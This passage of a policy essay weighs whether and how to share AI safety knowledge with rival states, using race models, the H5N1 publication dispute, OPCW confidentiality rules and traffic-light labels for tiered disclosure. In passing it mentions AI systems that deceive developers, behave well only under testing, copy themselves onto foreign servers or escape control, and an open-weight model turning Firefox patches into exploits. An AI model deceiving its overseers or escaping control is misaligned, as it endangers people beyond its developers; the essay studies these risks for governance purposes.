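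The NSA is considering going further than a pause. According to the Reuters story, its draft rules would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at significant findings. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work, much as under the "born secret" rule for nuclear research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

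The disagreement depends largely on how a rival would get the knowledge. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. If theft is the most likely route, a pause makes sense because each new discovery adds to what can be stolen. But if China's own researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mostly delays the people who would warn the defenders.

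The few available figures support Goldwasser's view. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the sources are anonymous, and AI researchers and cryptographers are frustrated with the pause, so the two-month figure may come from someone who wants it to end.

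### When publication helps defence more than attack

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out the standard way of thinking about whether to publish AI research. They asked whether publication would help people who want to do harm more than it would help people trying to stop them. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because it feared misuse.

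How much disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on how many people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

Disclosing software flaws usually does well on this test, because the maker can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field. If a model can write very persuasive lies, for example, there is no similar fix to send to the people who read them.

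Later writers disagreed about what this meant for releasing model weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) replied that what matters is marginal risk, or how much an open model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. This reply develops Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, which matters more as the gap between open-weight models and the leading models narrows.

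AI has since made publication riskier even for software flaws. The makers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 to do this with Firefox. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The fix is still worth publishing, but users now have much less time to install it.

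Defenders have the new models too. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsidered earlier views on open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert thought this was the start of real cyber harm from AI, but guessed that the effort to patch the internet had also sped up.

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help explain why Anthropic treated similar discoveries differently within a few months. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes two new attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so attackers gained little, while the people choosing new standards learned something they needed to know. The cryptographer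 Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new standards had begun but was far from finished. By contrast, the weaknesses that the companies withheld in December were in cryptography that people rely on now and that will take years to replace.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders could check some of the July results. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK takes a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result takes more expertise to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, someone has to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem. Nobody outside a small circle can check the findings that the companies withheld in December.

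The public therefore has to rely on official descriptions, and these conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US notices from 2 December. In its own notice, the NSA called the flaws a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint notice with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The price of bitcoin fell sharply, and its owners could not tell whether the flaws affected the cryptography that protects their money, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had named an algorithm.

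Secrecy can also lead people to repeat mistakes that others have already learned to avoid. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful new way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their own design against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept quiet. The secret lasted until the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. In the meantime, engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT had designed a cipher called FEAL, which was very weak against such attacks. The United States kept its advantage for about 16 years, and FEAL's users were left with a cipher that the Americans already knew how to attack. AI developers run the same risk when they hide failures along with methods, and late reports of incidents add to it.

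Secrecy can leave the public unable to judge what its government is doing. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

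In November, The Information reported that the Trump administration would not disclose details of its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Officials have good reasons to hide dangerous test questions, and perhaps the scores of unreleased models, but much weaker reasons to hide the general procedure, the thresholds or the number of models held back.

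Without that information, Congress cannot tell whether the tests catch dangerous models or whether officials treat companies equally. Other developers cannot learn what was wrong with a model the government stopped, and may release one with the same fault. Foreign governments have no good reason to rely on American results. If Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices with China goes ahead, Chinese officials might learn more about how the United States tests its models than the American public has been told.

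## Does giving a rival safety knowledge reduce the danger?

Most objections to sharing safety knowledge concern what else the recipient would learn, such as a better training method or the location of a weakness. But even if an agency could remove all of that and give a rival only a technique that made its AI safer without making it more powerful, sharing could still do harm. The rival might feel safe enough to take more risks, or use its better-controlled AI against other countries.

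Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models of races to study how rivals trade safety for speed. The models show which assumptions imply that sharing safety knowledge helps and which imply the opposite. They leave out most of politics, and their numbers are not forecasts.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers the disaster.

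A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, the teams do not care who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the follower could then overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − 0.2 to win, and that is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.5 × *s*. The two options are equally good when *s* is 0.4. If the leader were any safer, the follower would gain by overtaking, so 0.4 is as safe as the leader can afford to be, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general:

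leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.5, the leader could have taken every precaution. With no lead at all, neither team would take any.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) also argues that the size of the lead matters. He says that publishing algorithms and code could be dangerous near the end of a race because it would bring the competitors closer together. A leader with a close rival might have to skip the controls for an advanced AI if they took another six months to build and test. It might also have to reject a safe design that ran more slowly. But Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness.

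### Who should have a safety technique?

The example below extends Armstrong and colleagues' race model to test that judgement. They did not use the model for this purpose, and the example is not from their paper.

A laboratory discovers a technique that halves the speed cost of safety. A team with the technique loses only 0.05 of its score for each 0.1 of safety. Let *c*_L and *c*_F be the cost of a full unit of safety to the leader and the follower, which is 1 without the technique and 0.5 with it. The same reasoning as before gives:

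leader's safety = lead / (*c*_L − (1 − enmity) × *c*_F)

The leader can take every precaution if this comes to more than 1, or if the bottom of the fraction is zero or less. With the same lead and enmity as before, the results are:

| Who has the technique | Calculation | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 / (1 − 0.5 × 1) | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both teams | 0.2 / (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) | 0.8 | 20% |
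| Only the leader | 0.2 / (0.5 − 0.5 × 1) | 1 | 0% |
| Only the follower | 0.2 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) | About 0.27 | About 73% |

The world is much safer if both teams have the technique than if neither does, but a leader that already has it would make the race more dangerous by sharing it. Without the technique, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to catch a fully careful leader, so it prefers that the leader succeed with certainty, an outcome it values at 0.5. With the technique, the follower can be both fast and fairly safe, so overtaking becomes attractive and the leader has to drop some precautions to stay ahead. Even the follower ends up worse off, because its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

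The worst case is when only the follower has the technique. If a Chinese laboratory discovered the technique while behind its American competitors, it should want them to have it too, because that would cut the chance of disaster from 73% to 20%.

The harm from sharing also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, the follower's costs drop out of the formula, and the leader's safety is 0.4 whether or not it shares. A follower that gains nothing from the leader's success will try to overtake at any level of risk, so making its precautions cheaper does not change what the leader has to do.

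This is a valid but narrow counterexample to Bostrom's view. It holds only if there is a single winner whose AI is the only one that can cause a disaster, and if the leader spends its advantage on safety. Governments cannot rely on the leader to do this when they try to help the more careful side. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

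### When both sides deploy

In 2026, American and Chinese companies release comparable AI models within months of each other, and a model that comes second can still cause an accident, so a race with one winner is a poor description of AI development. If both sides deploy their systems and either system can cause a disaster, both have to be safe.

Suppose a state's AI has a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster and its rival's has a 0.4 chance. If accidents are independent, the chance that both avoid disaster is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Sharing a technique that raises the rival's chance to 0.8 would double the combined chance to 0.64. If the state instead made its own AI perfectly safe and left the rival alone, the combined chance would be only 0.4, because it cannot exceed that of the least safe state.

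The calculation assumes that neither side changes its behaviour. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which both sides choose their safety levels and the loser's safety also affects the risk. Both sides invest less in safety than they would if only the winner's safety mattered, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest version of the model, with an enmity of 0.9, giving the loser's safety as much weight as the winner's reduces each side's safety effort by up to 45%.

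A shared technique would therefore probably reach a rival that was not trying very hard to be safe. But sharing may also give the donor a reason to try harder, because precautions are worth more when the other side's AI is unlikely to cause a disaster anyway. In the example above, raising the donor's safety by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the chance of avoiding disaster when the rival's safety is 0.4, and 0.08 when it is 0.8.

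Accidents at different laboratories may also be correlated. Bostrom warns that openness could lead developers to build similar systems with the same flaw. If every laboratory relies on the same safeguard, it may fail everywhere at once. An agency could reduce this risk by sharing several methods, or by describing the fault and letting each laboratory design its own fix.

### Safety gains that competitors spend on speed

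Safety equipment can lead people to take more risks, a familiar problem called risk compensation. Some drivers who wear seatbelts drive a little faster, for example, which usually reduces the benefit without cancelling it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why competition can make this effect much stronger. It describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems at little cost. Every company and government learns of it, yet a few years later their systems are as risky as before, because each developer has used the extra safety to push its systems further in competition with its rivals.

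A second extension of the race model, also not in the original paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a new filter adds 0.1 to both teams' safety without slowing either down. If the leader kept its old precautions, its safety would rise to 0.5. The follower would then gain by dropping precautions and overtaking, since it would win with a safety of 0.3 and can expect only 0.25 from letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader drops 0.1 of its own precautions, which returns its safety to 0.4. The only lasting effect of the filter is that both teams finish sooner.

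A larger safety gain does reduce the danger. In the original race the follower has a safety level of 0.2, so a filter that provides 0.2 leaves the follower with no other precautions to drop. Any gain above 0.2 is a lasting improvement, and a filter worth 0.3 raises the leader's safety to 0.5. Modeling Cooperation reaches a similar conclusion. Safety improvements always reduce risk when developers already perform at the highest level they can practically reach, but a small improvement may only make somewhat careful developers less careful.

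Sharing a modest safety technique may therefore reduce the danger most when the recipient is reckless. A reckless rival is already going as fast as it can, whereas a moderately careful one could respond to the technique by giving up some of its other precautions.

The kind of technique also matters. The technique that halved the time needed for safety doubled the leader's safety when both teams had it, while the filter had no effect until it was large. Quicker precautions weaken the incentive to cut corners, because a team saves less time by skipping them. With a faster test for deception, for example, a laboratory that skipped the test would gain days instead of weeks. A filter, by contrast, protects a model whether or not its developer is careful about anything else. Filters are among the easiest safeguards to share, but competition may erode more of their benefit.

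Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that sharing safety knowledge could raise the total risk. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may lead competitors to pursue them. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because in its model the result depends on restrictive assumptions about how widely the safety improvement applies and how competitors win.

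There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development under varying levels of maximum risk. Falling behind drove them towards unsafe choices. Giving both sides a safety technique would still leave one of them behind, so it would not remove that pressure. But the participants faced a private risk in a game, and governments might react differently to a danger they share.

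### Does safer technology make it easier to slow down?

Rivals can also respond to a safety technique by changing their pace over several years, which the model of a single race cannot show. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

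In the simplest version, the danger beyond the threshold is a constant rate λ. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace and will race.
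- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm can gain by slowing down even if its rival does not.

In an example with α = 2 and β = 1, if safety advances at half of top speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so a danger of 0.3 leads to a race. If shared research lets safety advance at 90% of top speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same danger of 0.3 is enough to make the firms slow down, because they lose little by waiting for safety to catch up. But if the shared research instead reduced the danger of going beyond the threshold to 0.05, they would race again.

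Safety knowledge can therefore encourage restraint by shortening the wait for a safe system, or encourage racing by making an unsafe system less frightening. Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can remain stable however quickly safety advances, in a version of their model where the danger starts at zero and grows steadily as the firms move further ahead of the threshold.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares more safety research with a limit on speed in a scenario where three laboratories race through the last stage before AI surpasses the best human experts. The scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, an illustrative figure from another group's worked example. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A common rule on how much computing they put into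 capability research would reduce it to 4.1%.

The laboratories in Gan's analysis do more safety research but do not exchange techniques, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effects of sharing. The reason for the gap is still relevant to sharing, because each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and more safety work does not reduce the prize for arriving first.

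The model also complicates Bostrom's warning about publishing capability research. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real openness is slower and less complete, so it may create the situation Bostrom fears, in which competitors are closer together and each still has a chance to win.

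Sharing safety knowledge may help most as part of an agreement to slow down AI development. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), examines a pause by the United States and China in which both continue safety research. When they match each other's safety work, both gain more from cooperating and are less tempted to break the agreement. The leading country can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and receives the leader's discoveries in other fields.

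### What rivals learn about each other

Sharing a safety technique can also disclose capabilities. A laboratory that knows how to stop deception in agents that work for weeks evidently has such agents. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

They compared races in which nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

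| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both races are safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because teams that don't know whether they are ahead have less reason to gamble. In the first race, making all capabilities public adds to the danger because teams that discover they are close together cut corners to win. In the second, enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, so making them public reduces the danger compared with each team knowing only its own. Developers test their own models, so complete ignorance is no longer possible and the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

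Emery-Xu and colleagues make the race more realistic by adding luck. The team with the better performance usually wins, but not always:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × performance lead))

*m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when *m* is above about 6 and less dangerous below that. If a small lead does little to secure a win, rivals that discover they are close have less reason to sacrifice safety to gain one.

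They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 gave the Americans accurate information about a small gap and started a race into space.

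Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for openness about capabilities. If a firm can hide its progress, it can break a mutual slowdown and build a large lead before its rival responds. Restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer progress stays hidden. Disclosure may therefore help rivals keep an agreement, even though it may encourage them to cut corners when they have none. Sharing most safety techniques probably has little effect either way, because the United States and China can already judge the gap between them from the models their companies release.

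### Reliable control as a strategic asset

A more serious objection is that safety knowledge could make a hostile government more dangerous by giving it AI it can trust. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster and more dangerously. It expects more controllable AI to be used in more civilian and military systems of strategic importance. One risk is that an army might adopt a slightly safer but still unreliable system, which could then spark a crisis by accident. RAND also warns that China would become a more formidable competitor. This objection would be strongest if the safety technique worked perfectly.

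Alignment techniques make a system do what its developers intend, and some developers intend harm. A general who cannot be sure that AI agents will attack only the chosen target has a reason not to launch them, and a technique that solves this problem removes that reason. This does not require a capability externality, because the model may be far more useful as a weapon even if it scores no higher on any test of ability.

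Reliable control over AI also matters inside a country, because governments that want to use force against their own people need soldiers and police to obey. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup soon collapsed. Reliably obedient machines would have followed the order. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than AI accidents could reasonably conclude that a repressive state should never receive a dependable method of controlling AI.

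The race models give this objection too little weight. Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, the level at which a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster, and say that greater enmity is beyond the scope of their paper. A state that expected its rival to use advanced AI for conquest might well have an enmity of 1 or more, and would then gain nothing from making the rival's project more likely to succeed.

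A safety technique adds more to the danger of misuse if unreliability is what keeps the rival from using its AI. If a government would use its AI anyway, better control mainly prevents accidents. Companies continued to sell AI agents after the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, so unreliability has not kept agents out of commercial use. Armed forces may be more cautious, but if leaders trusted their systems more, they might be less willing to keep to the principle of human involvement that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on. The objection to sharing is therefore strongest for techniques that would make AI reliable enough to use in combat.

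### Why a hostile state's accidents still matter

The main reply is that a rival's accident may spread beyond the rival's borders. An AI system that copies itself onto foreign servers or helps create a virus can harm people who had no part in building it. RAND accepts this too and says the United States may again want to keep competitors safer for its own sake, as it did with the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Other states can also threaten or bargain with a hostile government, because it has cities, trade and leaders to protect, but they may have no such influence over an AI that nobody controls.

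The danger of an accident can be weighed against the danger of deliberate misuse. In the example where both sides deploy AI, sharing raises the chance of avoiding an accident from 0.32 to 0.64. Suppose it also creates a chance *x* that the rival, now in control of its AI, deliberately causes an equally bad catastrophe. Sharing is still worthwhile if 0.64 × (1 − *x*) is more than 0.32, which is true when *x* is below 50%.

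Sharing helps less when systems are safer. If one's own safety is 0.99 and sharing raises the rival's from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of avoiding an accident rises only from about 94% to 98%. Sharing then does more harm than good if it adds more than about 4 percentage points to the chance of deliberate catastrophe. Two officials who agree about the rival's intentions may therefore disagree about sharing if only one of them expects powerful AI to escape control. The limits would be higher if deliberate misuse would do less damage than an accident, for example if misuse would lead to a limited war and an accident to human extinction.

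Each member of an international agency would face a different balance of risks. Taiwan has more to fear from reliable Chinese military AI than Brazil does, while an AI that escaped human control could threaten both. An agency that considered only the total danger might share a safety technique over the objections of the countries most exposed to its misuse.

The misuse objection is also weaker for some kinds of safety knowledge than for others. A change to training that stops a model from deceiving its developers gives a government more control over that model. A test that detects the deception, or a report of what a similar model did, initially gives the government a reason not to trust its own system. A general who learns that the army's AI behaves well only during tests is more likely to delay using it. If the army's engineers later fix the problem, the test may give the general the confidence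 to use the AI. Until then, the test reduces the risk of both an accident and an attack.

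## How could an agency manage the boundary?

An agency would need a way to split the finding and a channel for delivering each part if it wanted to send a rival the test for deception but hold back the training change. In 2011 and 2012, American officials tried to split two scientific papers without such a channel, and eventually recommended that the journals publish nearly everything.

### The flu papers that nobody could share in part

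In 2011 two research groups with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to predict how flu will spread among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*.

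The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board wanted the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It also urged the government to set up a secure way to send those details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations.

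No such channel existed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes some of the obstacles to creating one. Countries supply virus samples under an international agreement that promises them a share of the benefits of the research, and some might have stopped if the United States had kept results from them. Export law was another obstacle, because basic research loses its exemption from US export controls if the government requires a security review before publication. A review meant to allow limited sharing could therefore require a scientist to get a licence before showing the results to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory.

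In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). The American board changed its advice in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the papers would not soon help anyone do harm, because the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, but the minority thought Fouchier's paper would.

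Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to take on the job. Since the new data and the lack of a channel both favoured publication, it is hard to say which mattered more. Members on both sides of the vote still saw a critical need for controlled access. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that Michael Osterholm, who disagreed with the majority, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

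An AI agency would need its channel, its legal exemptions and its list of approved recipients before the first difficult finding arrived. Its members would also have to require their laboratories to use the channel. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the flu board had no legal authority over publication. *Nature* later said it would not redact key details or limit access to selected readers in future.

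### Submission and review

The agency that funded the flu research did not know how sensitive the results were until the researchers submitted their papers. An AI agency could avoid this by having laboratories send a short notice as soon as they make an agreed type of finding, such as a new alignment technique or a serious incident. The notice would mark the sensitive passages and give reasons for protecting each one. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a similar rule for companies that want special protection for information it might pass to the IAEA. A company that has to justify protecting each passage is less likely to mark the whole document as secret.

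Some subjects could skip the review. Guest and Williams list topics that experts from rival countries can discuss at low risk, including how to carry out risk assessments and outside audits, what each country has learned from regulating AI, and which "red lines" no developer should cross. They also name three technical areas that probably add little capability:

- keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other
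- stopping a system from seeking power it was not told to seek
- detecting when a system behaves unusually.

The agency could approve general discussion of these subjects in advance, but not unpublished details. Guest and Williams warn that a developer who explains exactly how it audits a model may reveal the model's design or training data.

Reviewers would ask four questions about everything else:

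1. How much capability does the item add? Agency staff would test a model before and after applying a technique, whatever the laboratory calls it.
2. What does the item reveal about its source, such as an unreleased model's abilities or a gap in a company's security?
3. Could the recipient find it anyway, and how soon?
4. How much harm would withholding it do?

These questions cover most of the risks of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues describe, but not sabotage. If the item includes software or a trained model, someone also has to search it for hidden flaws.

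The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants for compliance with the ban on such weapons, uses a similar list. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), the director-general decides whether information is confidential by considering the damage that disclosure could do, the advantage it could give someone, the needs of verification, and the benefits of telling people how the treaty is working. If the information is confidential, only the possible damage and advantage determine how strictly staff must protect it.

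An AI agency should require a written answer to the fourth question every time. Reviewers can easily picture a leak, but the harm from withholding a warning may come months later, in another country, to people who never learn that the agency had one.

The third question can support either decision. People often argue that there is no point in withholding something a rival will soon discover, but there may also be little point in sharing it. Suppose the rival would need *T* months to find a method by itself. Until then, sharing would prevent an amount of harm *H* each month and add an amount of danger *C* each month by making the rival's AI more powerful. It would also have a one-off cost *S*, because of what it reveals about the source. Sharing is worthwhile if:

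T × (H − C) > S

If *H* is 5, *C* is 2 and *S* is 12 on some common scale, sharing is worthwhile only if the rival is more than four months from finding the method. If reviewers can reduce *S* to 3 by removing details, that threshold falls to one month. If *C* is larger than *H*, sharing does harm however long the rival would take. Nobody could measure these quantities precisely, and they would change over time, but reviewers who disagree could at least identify which ones they disagree about.

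### Removing the sensitive details

The treaty banning chemical weapons requires OPCW staff to put inspection reports into "less sensitive forms", if necessary, before sending them outside the OPCW and the inspected state. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also directs staff to store information, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. An AI agency could similarly replace a test score with "above the threshold", a method of attack with the general type of flaw it exploits, or a model's name with a code.

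A sanitised report may still allow readers to work out what is missing. AI agents have found ways to reduce alignment failures when given little more than a description of the problem, and an open-weight model has turned published Firefox patches into working attacks. The agency could therefore test each sanitised report by asking AI agents to reconstruct the missing part. If they succeed within a day, the redaction protects very little, and reviewers should decide whether to release or withhold the whole item. The agents would have to be about as capable as the recipient's, or the agency might wrongly conclude that a redaction was secure.

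### Choosing the recipients

Cybersecurity teams use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to tell recipients how far they may pass information on. An AI agency could adopt the labels as they are.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use by an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | A method of attack that still works |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A test for deception |
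| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | How to recognise a runaway agent |
| Green | The professional community, but not the public | The cause of a training fault |
| Clear | Everyone | A general warning |

The labels are quick to learn, and they describe how widely information may be shared rather than how sensitive it is. The OPCW also separates sensitivity from access. Its three levels of sensitivity depend on whether disclosure would be prejudicial, cause substantial damage or cause serious damage. Even at the highest level, every member state still receives whatever the treaty entitles it to see.

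But the traffic-light labels have no legal force. Someone who ignores one may lose the trust of other teams and receive no further information, which is a weak penalty for a government that already has what it wanted.

Microsoft has tested tiered access with companies in a rival state. Since 2008 it has run a programme that gives selected security firms early details of flaws in its software so that they can protect their customers. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking confidential information about a flaw in Windows. In 2025, after hackers attacked its SharePoint software, Microsoft looked into whether information had leaked from the programme again. It then stopped giving sample attack code to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. These firms now get a general description of the flaw when the fix comes out.

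This is a reasonable model for an AI agency, because Microsoft reduced the level of detail without cutting the firms off. The case also shows that a label cannot override the law of the country where the recipient works. The agency should assume that anything it gives a Chinese company may reach the Chinese government. It should also assume that anything it gives an American company may reach the US government, because American companies can receive secret legal orders to hand over data.

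### Release dates, appeals and declassification

Google's Project Zero, which usually gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, reported that they took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Deadlines may not explain the whole improvement, but the figures suggest that makers can meet them. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing which product had a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker, without giving technical details. An AI agency could do the same when it is safe to reveal that a problem exists.

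Long delays are harder to manage when many companies have to prepare. In June 2017 researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre. The companies involved planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system. Intel had told some customers in advance, reportedly including Chinese companies, but not the US government. The secret lasted about half a year, long enough to prepare many of the fixes, but companies outside the group had to rush. An AI agency should therefore agree on its recipients before an emergency.

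The agency could give its reviewers two weeks to assess an ordinary item and let any restriction expire after 90 days unless the reviewers renew it and give reasons. Open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the leading closed models, so a restriction that lasted for years by default would often continue after the information was no longer secret. Urgent warnings should go out within hours, on a standard form that members have approved in advance.

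A laboratory could appeal against the release of its finding, and a government or developer could appeal against a refusal to share. Nobody can appeal against the withholding of something they have never heard of, so the agency could publish a list of withheld items under neutral titles. When even a title would reveal too much, it could employ someone to argue for release. The chemical weapons treaty has a commission for disputes over breaches of confidentiality, but an AI agency needs a body that can also overrule excessive secrecy. That body might have two weeks to decide an appeal, and the restriction would stay in force until then unless the director judged that lives were at risk.

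The OPCW's rules on declassification would work badly for AI. Unless a state sets a time limit, its information stays classified indefinitely, and the OPCW needs the state's written consent to declassify it. Declassified information still needs separate approval before publication. States accept inspections partly because of such guarantees, but under similar rules a company could hide an old training mistake forever. An AI agency could require consent only for details that identify the source or its weaknesses, and let the general lesson become public when the restriction ends. Restrictions on knowledge that would help someone make a weapon should not expire automatically, because that knowledge may be just as dangerous in ten years.

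### Who can read the secrets?

Reviewers must understand a training method to judge how much it adds to capability. An agency that reviewed findings from every leading laboratory would therefore hold secrets that governments and companies would like to steal. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

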